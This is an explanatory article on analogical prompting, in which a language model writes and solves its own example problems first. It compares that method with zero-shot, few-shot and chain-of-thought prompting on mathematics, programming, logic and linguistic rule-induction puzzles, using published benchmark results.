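# Analogical prompting and rule induction: do a language model's own worked examples improve its accuracy?

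## What is being compared, and what is a rule-induction task?

Analogical prompting is a technique for getting better answers from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The prompt instructs the model to write and solve a few similar problems before solving the original one. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the technique in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* and tested it on mathematics, programming and a few logic tasks. Most of these tasks require applying known rules, whereas rule induction requires finding the rule behind a set of cases. A technique that helps a model apply rules may not help it find them. The relevant experiments also use "zero-shot" and "few-shot" in conflicting ways, so these terms need careful definition.

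### One problem, four prompts

A prompt is the input a model receives, usually text. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a longer answer costs more because it contains more tokens. *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques by Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), defines an exemplar as an example of a task being completed, placed inside the prompt. More strictly, an exemplar is a different problem, shown with its solution before the target problem, which is the one whose answer counts.

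A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the target problem is to find how many apples a cafeteria has after it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt also contained an exemplar about a man called Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the exemplar gave only Roger's total, 11, the model answered 27 to the apple problem. When the exemplar also gave the working (two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out its own working (23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9) and got the answer right.

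A model will also produce a chain of thought without an exemplar. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got one by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step." They compared the four resulting kinds of prompt on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The table shows the apple problem written as each kind of prompt, along with that kind's MultiArith score. Their few-shot prompts had eight exemplars, but the table shows only one.

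| Kind of prompt | What the model receives | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The apple question alone | 17.7% |
| Few-shot | Roger's question and the answer 11, then the apple question | 33.8% |
| Zero-shot with chain of thought | The apple question, then "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
| Few-shot with chain of thought | Roger's question, the working and the answer 11, then the apple question | 93.0% |

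The labels "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, which defined them by the number of demonstrations in the prompt. Zero-shot meant none, one-shot meant one, and few-shot meant as many as would fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. Later work mostly uses three to eight. In analogical prompting, the model sees exemplars before it answers, as in few-shot prompting, but it writes them itself, so the user supplies no more than in zero-shot prompting.

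The step-by-step sentence contains no arithmetic and doesn't change the model's internal settings. If adding it raises accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%, the model must already have had most of the ability reflected in the second score. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, without retraining it. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey, contrasts "elicitive" prompts with "naive" ones, where the answer should come straight after the question. Exemplars are harder to classify because they may teach the model a method or only make clear what sort of answer the user wants. For that reason, Schulhoff and colleagues warn that it is misleading to say, as people usually do, that a model "learns" from exemplars.

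These scores are old, and the prompting methods in the rows are less distinct than they were. *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ramji and Ramji, 2024), the main experiment on analogical prompting and rule induction, reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote out their reasoning whether or not the prompt asked for it. A plain zero-shot prompt to such a model is therefore already close to the method in the third row.

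### Finding a rule and applying one

Deduction applies a known rule to a particular case, while induction looks for the rule behind particular cases. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, separated the two with a single task, adding two-digit numbers in an unfamiliar base. In the deductive version, a solver told that the base is eight can add 76 and 76 by the ordinary procedure and get 174. In the inductive version, the solver learns only that 76 + 76 = 174 and has to find the base. Since 6 + 6 is twelve and the last digit written is 4, the base must divide the difference, which is eight. The digit 7 also occurs, so the base must be larger than seven, which leaves only eight.

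*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form of a rule-induction task. The solver sees some pairs (*x*, *y*) for which *y* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is an unknown function, and has to infer an *f* that also gives the right outputs for inputs it has not seen. This requirement excludes a rule that merely lists the pairs, because such a rule fits them perfectly but gives no output for any new input.

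Linguistics puzzles are the form of rule induction on which analogical prompting has had its most direct test. Ramji and Ramji print one from modeLing, a dataset whose makers wrote the puzzles themselves so that models would be unlikely to have met them in training. It concerns Rapa Nui, the Polynesian language of Easter Island. The puzzle supplies nine translated sentences, of which six are enough:

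| English | Rapa Nui |
|---|---|
| I see you | tike'a au koe |
| We see you | tike'a tātou koe |
| I hear you | ŋaro'a au koe |
| We hit the bird | pu'a tātou manu |
| The person hits me | pu'a taŋata au |
| We bite the bone | ŋau tātou ivi |

The task is to translate "The bird bites you." In the first two rows, the English sentences differ only in their subject and the Rapa Nui ones only in their middle word, so *au* is "I" and *tātou* is "we." The first and third rows differ only in the verb in English and the first word in Rapa Nui, so *tike'a* is "see" and *ŋaro'a* is "hear." The last word, *koe*, doesn't change, so it must be "you." The order is therefore verb, subject, object. In "We hit the bird," the verb comes first and the object last, so *pu'a* is "hit" and *manu* is "bird." By the same reasoning, *ŋau* is "bite." The Rapa Nui sentences have no word for "the."

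In the data, "bird" occurs only as the object of a verb, but the test sentence needs it as the subject, so its form might change. "The person hits me" is some evidence that it doesn't, because *au* means "me" there and "I" earlier. The same row shows that *pu'a* means both "hit" and "hits," so *ŋau* should also work for "bites." Putting the verb, subject and object in that order gives *ŋau manu koe*, which is the reference answer.

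That last step was only a good bet, because a language could mark nouns and leave pronouns unmarked, and six sentences aren't enough to rule that out. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) treats this as the basic difference between the two kinds of reasoning, since deduction is deterministic while induction is inherently probabilistic. The solver looks for the simplest rule that fits, and the puzzle's author has to make sure that one rule is clearly the simplest.

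Rule-induction tasks take many other forms. In list functions, the solver sees lists of numbers before and after an operation and must infer the operation. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, the first two pairs fit both "take the smallest item" and "take the first item," and a third pair rules out "take the smallest item." The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and its smaller version, MiniARC, use coloured grids, and the rule is a transformation such as moving an object or swapping two colours. Artificial command languages such as MiniSCAN pair strings of invented words with sequences of outputs, and the solver must infer the grammar. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models infer a game's hidden rule from a transcript of play. Most of these tasks, including the Rapa Nui puzzle, also require deduction because the solver must apply the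 rule after finding it, so a wrong answer alone does not show which step failed.

### What counts as a right answer

Such puzzles are usually scored by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. *ŋau koe manu* has every word right but two of them swapped, so it scores zero, just as gibberish would. Ramji and Ramji concede that this is crude, since some languages allow more than one word order and there may be more than one correct translation. Exact match also penalises bad formatting. Their weaker models often didn't follow the prompt's format, so Ramji and Ramji checked those responses by hand for the right answer.

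Exact match is harsh, but the softer alternatives look worse for comparing prompts. Ramji and Ramji also computed chrF2, which gives partial credit for shared runs of characters. Adding the translated sentences that make a puzzle solvable raised GPT-4o's exact-match score from 1.10% to 59.19%, but its chrF2 score only from 37.50 to 39.47. A measure that changes so little when a puzzle becomes solvable is not much use for comparing prompts.

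Exact match can also be too lenient, because it checks only the answer and not the rule behind it, so an answer reached by luck or partial understanding passes. Qiu and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, which counts a task as solved only if the model gets every unseen case right. On MiniSCAN, with an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 gave the right output for 61.7% of the cases but solved none of the 100 tasks, so it wasn't applying the full grammar consistently.

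### A trap in the vocabulary

Ramji and Ramji call the translated sentences in the Rapa Nui puzzle exemplars, and they look like exemplars, since each is a small translation problem with its solution attached. But they are also the only evidence about the language, so no instruction, however clear, could replace them. In contrast, Schulhoff and colleagues illustrate one-shot prompting with a prompt that pairs the English "Night" with the Spanish "Noche," then gives "Morning" followed by a blank. A model that knows Spanish needs the first pair only to see what the user wants, and it could still answer if the words "translate into Spanish" replaced that pair.

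Sentences like these are the puzzle's given data, which are part of the target problem. An exemplar would be another whole puzzle, say in Spanish, with its own data, question and worked solution. One can tell the two apart by deleting them, since a problem is still complete without its exemplars but can't be solved without its given data.

The two usages of "zero-shot" produce baselines that can't be compared. Yasunaga and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-turbo scored 75.0% "0-shot" on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when it saw the complete problem and no others. Ramji and Ramji report that the same model scored 0% "zero-shot" on modeLing, where it was told to translate a phrase from an unknown language without seeing the problem's data. None of the ten models they tried got above 1.47% in this condition. They included it partly to check for leakage, since a model that could answer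 several such questions had probably seen the answers before. Their "few-shot" condition includes the data, so it is zero-shot in the sense used for GSM8K. GPT-4o scored 59.19% in that condition, and a gain from analogical prompting should be measured against that score. A gain over the 1.10% it scored without the data would be uninformative, because almost any prompt that included the data would produce one.

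The puzzle studies also use "zero-shot" in different ways. In *Linguini*, a benchmark drawn from the International Linguistic Olympiad, Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues (2024) keep the given data in their zero-shot prompt and call the version without it "no context." GPT-4o scored 14.65% with the data and 1.45% without it. Cheng and colleagues' zero-shot prompt states the rule and asks the model to apply it, which tests deduction.

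| Study | What the "zero-shot" prompt contains | What the "shots" are |
|---|---|---|
| Yasunaga and colleagues | The complete problem | Other problems, solved |
| Ramji and Ramji | The test phrase without the given data | The puzzle's own given data |
| Sánchez and colleagues | The complete puzzle | Solved questions about other languages |
| Cheng and colleagues | The rule and a case to apply it to | Input-output pairs that follow the rule |

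A single study can mix the categories. One of Ramji and Ramji's baselines, "few-shot with rationales," opens with a small Spanish puzzle and a step-by-step explanation of how to work out that *manzana roja* means "red apple." Because this is a true exemplar, written by people, this baseline is the closest in their experiment to few-shot prompting as Wei and colleagues practised it.

### Why the prompt matters to an evaluator

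People who evaluate models usually want to know what a model can do, but a score also depends on the prompt, sometimes heavily. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changing only the order of the exemplars could move GPT-3's score on a sentence classification test from 54.3% to 93.4%. On the linguistic puzzles, Ramji and Ramji tried two wordings of the instruction with the same data. The first didn't mention the translated sentences, and the second told the model to use only those sentences. The second wording lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 25.74% to 12.50% and raised that of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, from 11.76% to 22.43%, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

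A low score on a rule-induction test may therefore mean that the model can't find the rule, or that it could have found it with a different prompt. Analogical prompting is attractive to try here because it needs no human-written examples, and when one model does all the writing, it gets no solved problems from outside. The question is whether a model finds the rule more often when it first writes and solves similar problems of its own, given the same data either way.

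## How does analogical prompting work, in one pass and in two stages?

Analogical prompting is named after the way people often solve an unfamiliar problem, by remembering a similar one and reusing its solution. Yasunaga and colleagues quote a question from the mathematician George Polya, "do I know a related problem?", and their prompt gets a model to act on it. They also took a standard for good examples from the psychology of analogy, which is that an example should share the new problem's structure and not just its wording. The likeness to human thinking is limited, because a person recalls a problem whose answer they already know, while a model may make one up and solve it wrongly, and the method includes no check.

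### The one-pass version

In the notation of Yasunaga and colleagues, *x* is a problem and *y* its solution, which may include a rationale *r* (the working) as well as an answer *a*. A prompting method is a function φ that turns the problem into an input text φ(*x*). The model reads that text and writes its attempt at a solution, *ŷ* = LLM(φ(*x*)). On this view, prompting methods differ only in φ:

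| Method | φ(*x*) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | *x* |
| Zero-shot with chain of thought | *x*, then "think step by step" |
| Few-shot with chain of thought | *x*₁ *r*₁ *a*₁ … *x*ₖ *r*ₖ *a*ₖ, then *x* |
| Analogical, one pass | *x*, then an instruction to write and solve *K* related problems before solving *x* |

*Let's Be Self-generated via Step by Step* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) writes the model's output in the last case as *x*₁ *r*₁ *a*₁ … *x*ₖ *r*ₖ *a*ₖ *x* *r* *a*. A few-shot prompt followed by its answer forms the same sequence. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own output, so exemplars it has written can guide the answer much as exemplars in the prompt would.

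The prompt has three parts, each under its own heading. The first states the problem. The second contains the instruction "Recall three relevant and distinct problems" and asks for a description and an explained solution of each. The third tells the model to solve the initial problem. Yasunaga and colleagues mark the headings with hash signs, which they found help the model keep its response in order. As pseudocode:

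```
one_pass(x, K):
    prompt = x
             + "Write K relevant, distinct problems and solve each."
             + "Then solve the initial problem."
    output = LLM(prompt)     # K exemplars, then the solution to x
    return the last answer in output
```

One of their examples comes from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. An airline has three steak meals and three fish meals for a crew of six and hands them out at random. What is the probability that both pilots get fish? Before answering, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote these three exemplars:

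| Generated problem | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bag holds 5 red and 3 blue balls. Two come out. Are both red? | 5/8 × 4/7 | 5/14 |
| A box holds 10 red and 5 blue marbles. Three come out. Are all red? | 10/15 × 9/14 × 8/13 | 24/91 |
| A bag holds 4 green, 3 red and 2 blue marbles. Two come out. Are both green? | 4/9 × 3/8 | 1/6 |

The full prompt also tells the model to copy out the initial problem directly after the exemplars, where a few-shot prompt would put it. The model did so and then reasoned that the first pilot gets fish with probability 3/6, which leaves two fish meals among five, so the second gets fish with probability 2/5. The product is 1/5, which is correct.

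The exemplars have nothing to do with airlines, but they share the problem's key feature, that each draw changes what is left for the next. A solver who missed this would multiply 3/6 by 3/6 and get 1/4. However, the three exemplars barely differ from one another, although the prompt asked for distinct ones. A single correct answer also doesn't show that the model needed the exemplars.

For OpenAI's older text-davinci models, Yasunaga and colleagues also put a demonstration of how to generate exemplars into the prompt.

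### How many exemplars, and how different?

Yasunaga and colleagues varied the number of exemplars from one to five, using GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Exemplars | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 77.0% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 37.1% |

They conclude that three to five exemplars work best, and they used five for GSM8K and three for everything else. They think one exemplar gives a weak result because the model relies on it too heavily. With three or more exemplars, the differences are too small to mean much. If they used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the gap between three exemplars and five is about four questions.

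The prompt includes a request for distinct problems because some models otherwise write the same problem repeatedly. When the exemplars weren't diverse, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 75.9% on GSM8K and from 37.3% to 35.2% on MATH. The lower figures are close to those for a single exemplar, which is consistent with several near-copies helping about as much as one.

Examples that nearly copy the target problem can also do harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, using questions from a dataset and reasoning written by the model. In one problem, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each, so the rest will take 63 minutes. When the prompt contained very similar questions about chefs and potatoes, which the model had wrongly solved by working out the time for all the potatoes, it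 repeated the mistake and answered 135. When the prompt contained unrelated questions, it answered 63, even though one of those solutions was wrong too.

Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity." They took the 128 MultiArith questions that text-davinci-002 got wrong with "Let's think step by step" and retried them with exemplars. The model still got 46.9% wrong when the exemplars were similar questions, compared with 25.8% when they were random. On two other datasets, they used reasoning from the training sets' annotations instead of the model's own, and similar questions did better than random ones. So similar exemplars seem to hurt when their solutions are unreliable. Analogical prompting runs this risk because it asks for similar problems and has the same model solve them.

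More exemplars aren't always better. In *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) found that self-generated exemplars often worked best in smaller numbers than human-written ones, for instance two. They argue that fewer are needed because the model writes them for a single question, while a fixed set has to cover every kind of question in a dataset. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, accuracy dropped slightly as the number of exemplars grew. The generated programs averaged about 7 lines, compared with 7.8 for the reference solutions, and Li and colleagues suspect that a run of easy examples led the model to underestimate the task's difficulty.

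### Writing a tutorial first

For harder tasks, Yasunaga and colleagues have the model write down general knowledge before its exemplars. They add the instruction "Identify core concepts in the problem and provide a tutorial." They introduced this step for competitive programming, where a model may otherwise follow the details of its exemplars too closely and fail to generalise.

Their example gives a sequence of ones and twos and asks for the smallest *k* such that the product of the first *k* numbers equals the product of the rest. GPT-3.5-turbo named a running product as the relevant technique, explained it in a short tutorial, and then wrote three programming problems that use it. They report that without the tutorial, models tended to write exemplars about palindromic sequences, which look similar but need a different method.

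The third of those exemplars is almost the same as the target problem, and its program is wrong. It compares the first *k* numbers with the last *k*, so for the sequence 2, 2, 2 it returns 1, although no valid split exists. The model then wrote a correct program for the target problem, which compares the right products, so it did not simply copy its exemplar here.

The order matters in principle, since a tutorial can shape the exemplars only if it comes first. In a test on 50 problems, putting the tutorial first instead of last raised the share of programs correct on the first attempt from 14% to 15%, and the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 27% to 29%. One percentage point is half a problem here, so this is weak evidence for putting the tutorial first. The tutorial helped less on grade-school mathematics and the logic tasks, probably because these are simpler.

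The main experiment on linguistic puzzles did not use a tutorial, although one seems well suited to rule induction, where it could explain how to compare cases that differ in one respect.

### The two-stage version

Ramji and Ramji adapted analogical prompting to translation puzzles like the one about Rapa Nui and split it into two calls. The first goes to a generator and the second to a solver, which may be the same model.

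```
two_stage(data, phrase, name):
    # first call
    puzzles = GENERATOR(
        "Identify a few languages in the same family as " + name
        + "For each, write a puzzle into English and one from English."
        + data + phrase)

    # second call
    output = SOLVER(
        "Use the example puzzles and the generated ones to translate."
        + data + puzzles + phrase)
    return the answer in output
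```

If the target language is Montenegrin, for example, the generator should identify it as Slavic, choose a better-documented relative such as Croatian, and write puzzles in that language. The solver then gets these puzzles and the Montenegrin data. The idea is that a model with little or no ability in the target language may still be able to use a related one with similar grammar.

A real output for Ngadha, an Austronesian language, gives a better sense of what the solver receives. GPT-4o named the family and a subgroup, chose two relatives called Rembong and Lamaholot, and wrote six phrases in each direction for each of them, 24 in all. Four of the Rembong ones are:

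| Rembong, according to GPT-4o | English |
|---|---|
| ua gina | big house |
| rehu gina | big river |
| watu lin | long stone |
| jalan lin | long road |

A reader can work out from these exemplars that *gina* means "big," *lin* means "long," and adjectives follow their nouns, but the model doesn't write any of this out. It gives only phrases and their translations, whereas the ball-and-marble exemplars came with full explanations.

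The two kinds of exemplar would therefore have to help in different ways. The marble problems demonstrate a method, while the Rembong phrases hint at the rule itself, since adjectives that follow nouns in a related language may also do so in Ngadha. In the Rapa Nui puzzle, the data left open whether a noun changes its form when it becomes the subject. A related language in which nouns keep their form would give more reason to accept the obvious answer. This is closer to bringing in outside evidence than to practising on similar problems, and the evidence is only as reliable as the generator's knowledge.

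That knowledge is uneven across models and languages. Ramji and Ramji checked the outputs for 272 puzzle questions and found that Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, named a correct language family for 91.5% of them and GPT-4o for 74.3%. For Bangime, a language spoken in Mali that has no known relatives, the generator either used languages from the same region or invented one, in one case called "Xangime." Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, invented three languages for a puzzle about Kalam and labeled them fictional. Invented languages can't provide independent evidence about real grammar, although they may repeat patterns from the given data in a clearer form.

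The phrases may be made up even when the language is real. Ramji and Ramji could not reliably check them because few people know these languages, so they passed every generated puzzle to the solver.

They also tried a one-pass version on the same puzzles. When the solver starts on its answer, it has different material in front of it in the two versions:

| | One-pass version | Two-stage version |
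|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write three puzzles into English and three from English, then solve the target problem | Solve the target problem |
| Target language in the instructions | "Language" | Its real name |
| Given data and test phrase | Included | Included |
| Generated puzzles | The solver's own, from earlier in the same output | Pasted in from the first call, possibly by another model |

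The second row matters when comparing scores because the two-stage instructions, as Ramji and Ramji print them, have a slot for the language's name, while the one-pass instructions call for puzzles from "the same family as Language." Unless the name also appeared beside the data, the one-pass model had to guess the family from a handful of sentences. The baseline prompts also use the word "Language." A difference in scores could therefore come partly from the name rather than the number of calls.

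A smaller oddity is that the second prompt refers to "the puzzles that you have generated" even when a different model wrote them.

Splitting the method into two stages makes each prompt simpler. Luo and colleagues note that the one-pass version needs a model that is good at following instructions. Two stages also let a user inspect, repair or replace the exemplars between calls, or have one model write them and another use them. Yasunaga and colleagues considered generating exemplars separately but chose a single pass because it was more convenient and, on their tasks, about as accurate. Ramji and Ramji, however, found a large difference in accuracy on puzzles.

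### Other methods that build exemplars automatically

*Self-Generated In-Context Learning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2022) had a model write its own examples for text classification a year before analogical prompting. Kim and colleagues believed they were the first to do this. To classify a film review, their method shows the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J the review and asks it to write others with a stated label, such as "negative." Eight generated reviews then go into the prompt as examples. Because the model writes text to fit a given label, it has no problem to solve and no reasoning to get wrong. Eight generated examples did better than up to five real ones, so Kim and colleagues estimate that a generated example is worth about 0.6 of a real one. Examples also helped more when the model saw the target review while writing them than when it saw only the label.

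Self-contemplation prompting, introduced by Li and colleagues, is the method most similar to the two-stage version. In the first call, the model sees the target problem and writes exemplars for it, with or without reasoning. The second call uses them as an ordinary few-shot prompt. Between the calls, Li and colleagues have the model try again if a generated answer isn't in the required format, for instance if it gives the text of a multiple-choice option instead of its letter. This check doesn't catch exemplars that are correctly formatted but wrong.

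*Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work further. The model writes several new problems in one call, solves each in a separate call, and answers the target problem in a last call. Solving them separately prevents a mistake in one exemplar from spreading to the next. The prompt asks for "new," "diverse" and "creative" problems to avoid the "copying effect," in which a model repeats the answer attached to a very similar example. *Auto-ICL* (Yang, Ma and Wei, 2023) has the model write instructions as well as examples, which makes it similar to the tutorial variant.

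Zhang and colleagues' Auto-CoT takes its questions from the dataset and has the model write only the reasoning. It groups the questions by similarity, picks a typical one from each group, and has the model solve it step by step. Because the exemplars come from different groups, a type of question that the model always gets wrong should produce only one faulty exemplar. But the method needs an existing collection of questions, and, as *CDW-CoT* (2025) notes, it uses the same exemplars for every problem in the dataset.

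Retrieval instead selects exemplars for each problem from a set of problems that already have solutions. Yasunaga and colleagues used this as a baseline, with a program that measures text similarity and picks the five training problems closest to the target. Retrieved solutions are more reliable than generated ones, but somebody must already have collected and solved suitable problems, and there may be few for puzzles in little-known languages.

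Luo and colleagues address a weakness in all methods that have the model generate its own problems. If the target problem is hard, similar problems will be hard too, and the model may fail at them. Their method, LBS3, borrows from curriculum learning, the practice of training a model on easy material before difficult material. The model first writes and solves problems easier than the target. It then writes problems analogous to the target and solves them using the easy ones as exemplars. Finally, it attempts the target with both sets of solved problems in its context.

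Luo and colleagues tested whether adding easy problems improved Llama-3-70B's solutions to analogous problems. Ten graduate students checked the solutions it wrote for samples of 50 target problems. For GSM8K, 92.6% of the analogous problems had correct solutions without any easy problems, and 96.0% did with two. On a BIG-Bench task about coloured objects, the share rose from 78.7% to 84.0%. But in tests with three exemplars across several models and tasks, using only easy problems always gave the lowest accuracy, while two easy problems plus one analogous problem usually gave the highest. The easy problems apparently help by improving the solution to the analogous problem, which is the more useful guide to the target.

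### What each question costs

Yasunaga and colleagues describe the cost of their method only in words: it writes more than zero-shot prompting does, and compared with few-shot prompting it reads less and writes more. The procedures themselves allow a more exact comparison. Let *p* be the length in tokens of the target problem, *s* that of its solution, *e* that of one solved exemplar and *q* that of the exemplar's question alone. With three exemplars, and leaving out the fixed instructions, the costs for each target problem are:

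| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | *p* | *s* |
| Few-shot | 1 | *p* + 3*e* | *s* |
| Analogical, one pass | 1 | *p* | 3*e* + *s* |
| Analogical, two stages | 2 | 2*p* + 3*e* | 3*e* + *s* |
| Self-ICL | 5 | 2*p* + 3*e* + 3*q* | 3*e* + *s* |
| LBS3, two easy problems and one analogous | 6 | 3*p* + 5*e* + 3*q* | 3*e* + *s* |

All four methods that generate exemplars produce the same amount of text if their exemplars are equally long. The extra calls add only input, since each new call must include text that an earlier one produced. Output affects speed more than input does, because a model generates one token at a time but can process its input all at once. In general, Self-ICL needs *K* + 2 calls and LBS3 needs *K* + 3, although Luo and colleagues note that one call can generate both the easy and the analogous problems. They put LBS3's running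 time at 1 to 1.1 times that of Self-ICL.

In GPT-3.5-turbo's output for the pilots problem, the three exemplars take up about 330 words, the copy of the problem 54 and the solution 77, so the whole output is about six times as long as the solution alone. For translation puzzles, the exemplars are shorter because they contain no working, but *p* includes all the given data, which may run to 20 translated sentences. In the two-stage version, the model reads those sentences twice.

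## On which tasks did it first beat zero-shot and few-shot prompting?

Analogical prompting was more accurate than zero-shot prompting on every kind of task Yasunaga and colleagues tried, and more accurate than few-shot prompting on almost every one. They tested two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming problems and five logic tasks. Several of the gains were only one to three percentage points, and most were larger over zero-shot prompting than over few-shot prompting.

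The main baselines were zero-shot prompts with and without the step-by-step instruction, and a few-shot prompt that put the same exemplars, with a chain of thought, before every problem in a dataset. The few-shot prompt used five exemplars from the training sets for GSM8K and MATH, which include worked solutions, and three exemplars with hand-written reasoning for the other tasks. The self-generated exemplars were therefore better suited to the target problem than these fixed ones, but less reliable because the model could get them wrong.

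### Mathematics

These are the scores for GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Prompt | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.0% | 33.0% |
| Zero-shot with chain of thought | 75.8% | 33.9% |
| Few-shot with chain of thought | 76.7% | 34.9% |
| Analogical, one pass | 77.8% | 37.3% |

Analogical prompting beat zero-shot chain of thought by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH. It beat few-shot prompting by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH.

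The 1.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, because two prompts with similar scores may solve quite different questions. When Li and colleagues compared self-generated exemplars with human-written ones on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the totals were nearly equal, but on about 22% of the questions one prompt succeeded and the other failed. If the prompts in the table disagreed as often, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points. On MATH's full test set of 5,000 problems, the same rate of disagreement would give a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance would rarely produce a lead of 2.4 points.

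MATH covers algebra, geometry, probability and other topics, so five fixed exemplars can't suit all of its problems. Li and colleagues say this is why self-generated exemplars also did better in their own test on MATH, where GPT-3.5-turbo scored 33.5% with them and 31.2% with human-written ones. But GPT-4's own exemplars were just as specific to each problem, and it scored 41.9% with them and 42.3% with human-written ones, so specificity can't be the whole explanation.

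### Programming

The programming problems came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Yasunaga and colleagues counted how often a model's first program was correct and how often at least one of ten was.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, first program | GPT-3.5-turbo, any of ten | GPT-4, first program | GPT-4, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8% | 24% | 16% | 30% |
| Zero-shot with chain of thought | 9% | 27% | 16% | 31% |
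| Few-shot with chain of thought | 11% | 27% | 17% | 31% |
| Analogical, exemplars only | 13% | 25% | 17% | 32% |
| Analogical, tutorial and exemplars | 15% | 29% | 19% | 37% |

Exemplars alone did little here. With them, GPT-3.5-turbo scored two points higher than with few-shot prompting on its first program and two points lower over ten programs, while GPT-4's scores barely changed. Only the version with the tutorial beat every baseline for both models on both measures. The test had just 50 problems, which the models attempted twice, so even the largest lead over few-shot prompting (37% against 31%) amounts to three problems per run. If the method helped on these problems, the tutorial contributed at least as much as the exemplars.

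### Logic tasks

The largest gains came on BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tests for language models. Yasunaga and colleagues chose five of its tasks. In word sorting, the model puts words in alphabetical order. In logical deduction, it works out the order of five objects from clues, and in temporal sequences, it works out when a person could have gone somewhere, given the rest of their day. The remaining two ask about the colours of objects in a described scene and whether an argument is valid. All the scores are for GPT-3.5-turbo, and both the few-shot and the second zero-shot column include a chain of thought:

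| Task | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, step by step | Few-shot | Analogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 66.8% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 75.2% |
| Logical deduction | 30.0% | 35.2% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| Temporal sequences | 40.4% | 44.8% | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| Coloured objects | 50.4% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Formal fallacies | 53.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 58.8% |

On temporal sequences, three hand-written exemplars scored 0.4 points higher than the model's own, a difference of one question in 250, so the two methods effectively tied. Analogical prompting made its largest gain over zero-shot chain of thought on this task, 12.8 points, but the hand-written exemplars gained just as much. On word sorting, logical deduction and coloured objects, by contrast, few-shot prompting barely improved on zero-shot chain of thought, while analogical prompting scored five to eight points higher than either.

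Chen and colleagues tested Self-ICL, their more divided version of the same idea, on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of the collection. Four of those tasks match ones in the table above. Here are the two teams' results side by side, with zero-shot chain of thought on the left of each arrow and self-generated exemplars on the right:

| Task | Yasunaga and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Chen and colleagues, text-davinci-003 |
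|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 35.2% → 41.6% | 37.6% → 40.8% |
| Temporal sequences | 44.8% → 57.6% | 64.8% → 52.0% |
| Coloured objects | 61.6% → 68.0% | 68.0% → 67.6% |
| Formal fallacies | 55.6% → 58.8% | 55.2% → 56.8% |

On temporal sequences, the 12.8-point gain with GPT-3.5-turbo became a 12.8-point loss with the other model. The models and procedures differ, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that the gain depended on how badly GPT-3.5-turbo did without exemplars. The other model started at 64.8%, so it had more correct answers that flawed exemplars could turn wrong. Across all 23 tasks, Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.5%, a smaller gain than the five original tasks would suggest. Accuracy improved on 16 tasks, fell on five and didn't change on two.

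### Li and colleagues' comparison

The broadest early test besides these came from Li and colleagues, whose self-contemplation prompting is close to the two-stage version. They asked whether exemplars need to come from people at all. Their tests included GSM8K, MATH, school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, and two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. (The science set also goes by "ARC", but it has nothing to do with the coloured grids of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.) In every column below, the model writes a chain of thought:

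| Task | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, few-shot | GPT-3.5, own exemplars | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, few-shot | GPT-4, own exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.7% | 31.2% | 33.5% | 32.6% | 42.3% | 41.9% |
| GSM8K | 73.4% | 77.4% | 77.0% | 86.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Science questions | 84.1% | 87.9% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| MMLU | 60.5% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 82.2% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
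| C-Eval | 50.5% | 53.1% | 54.6% | 64.4% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

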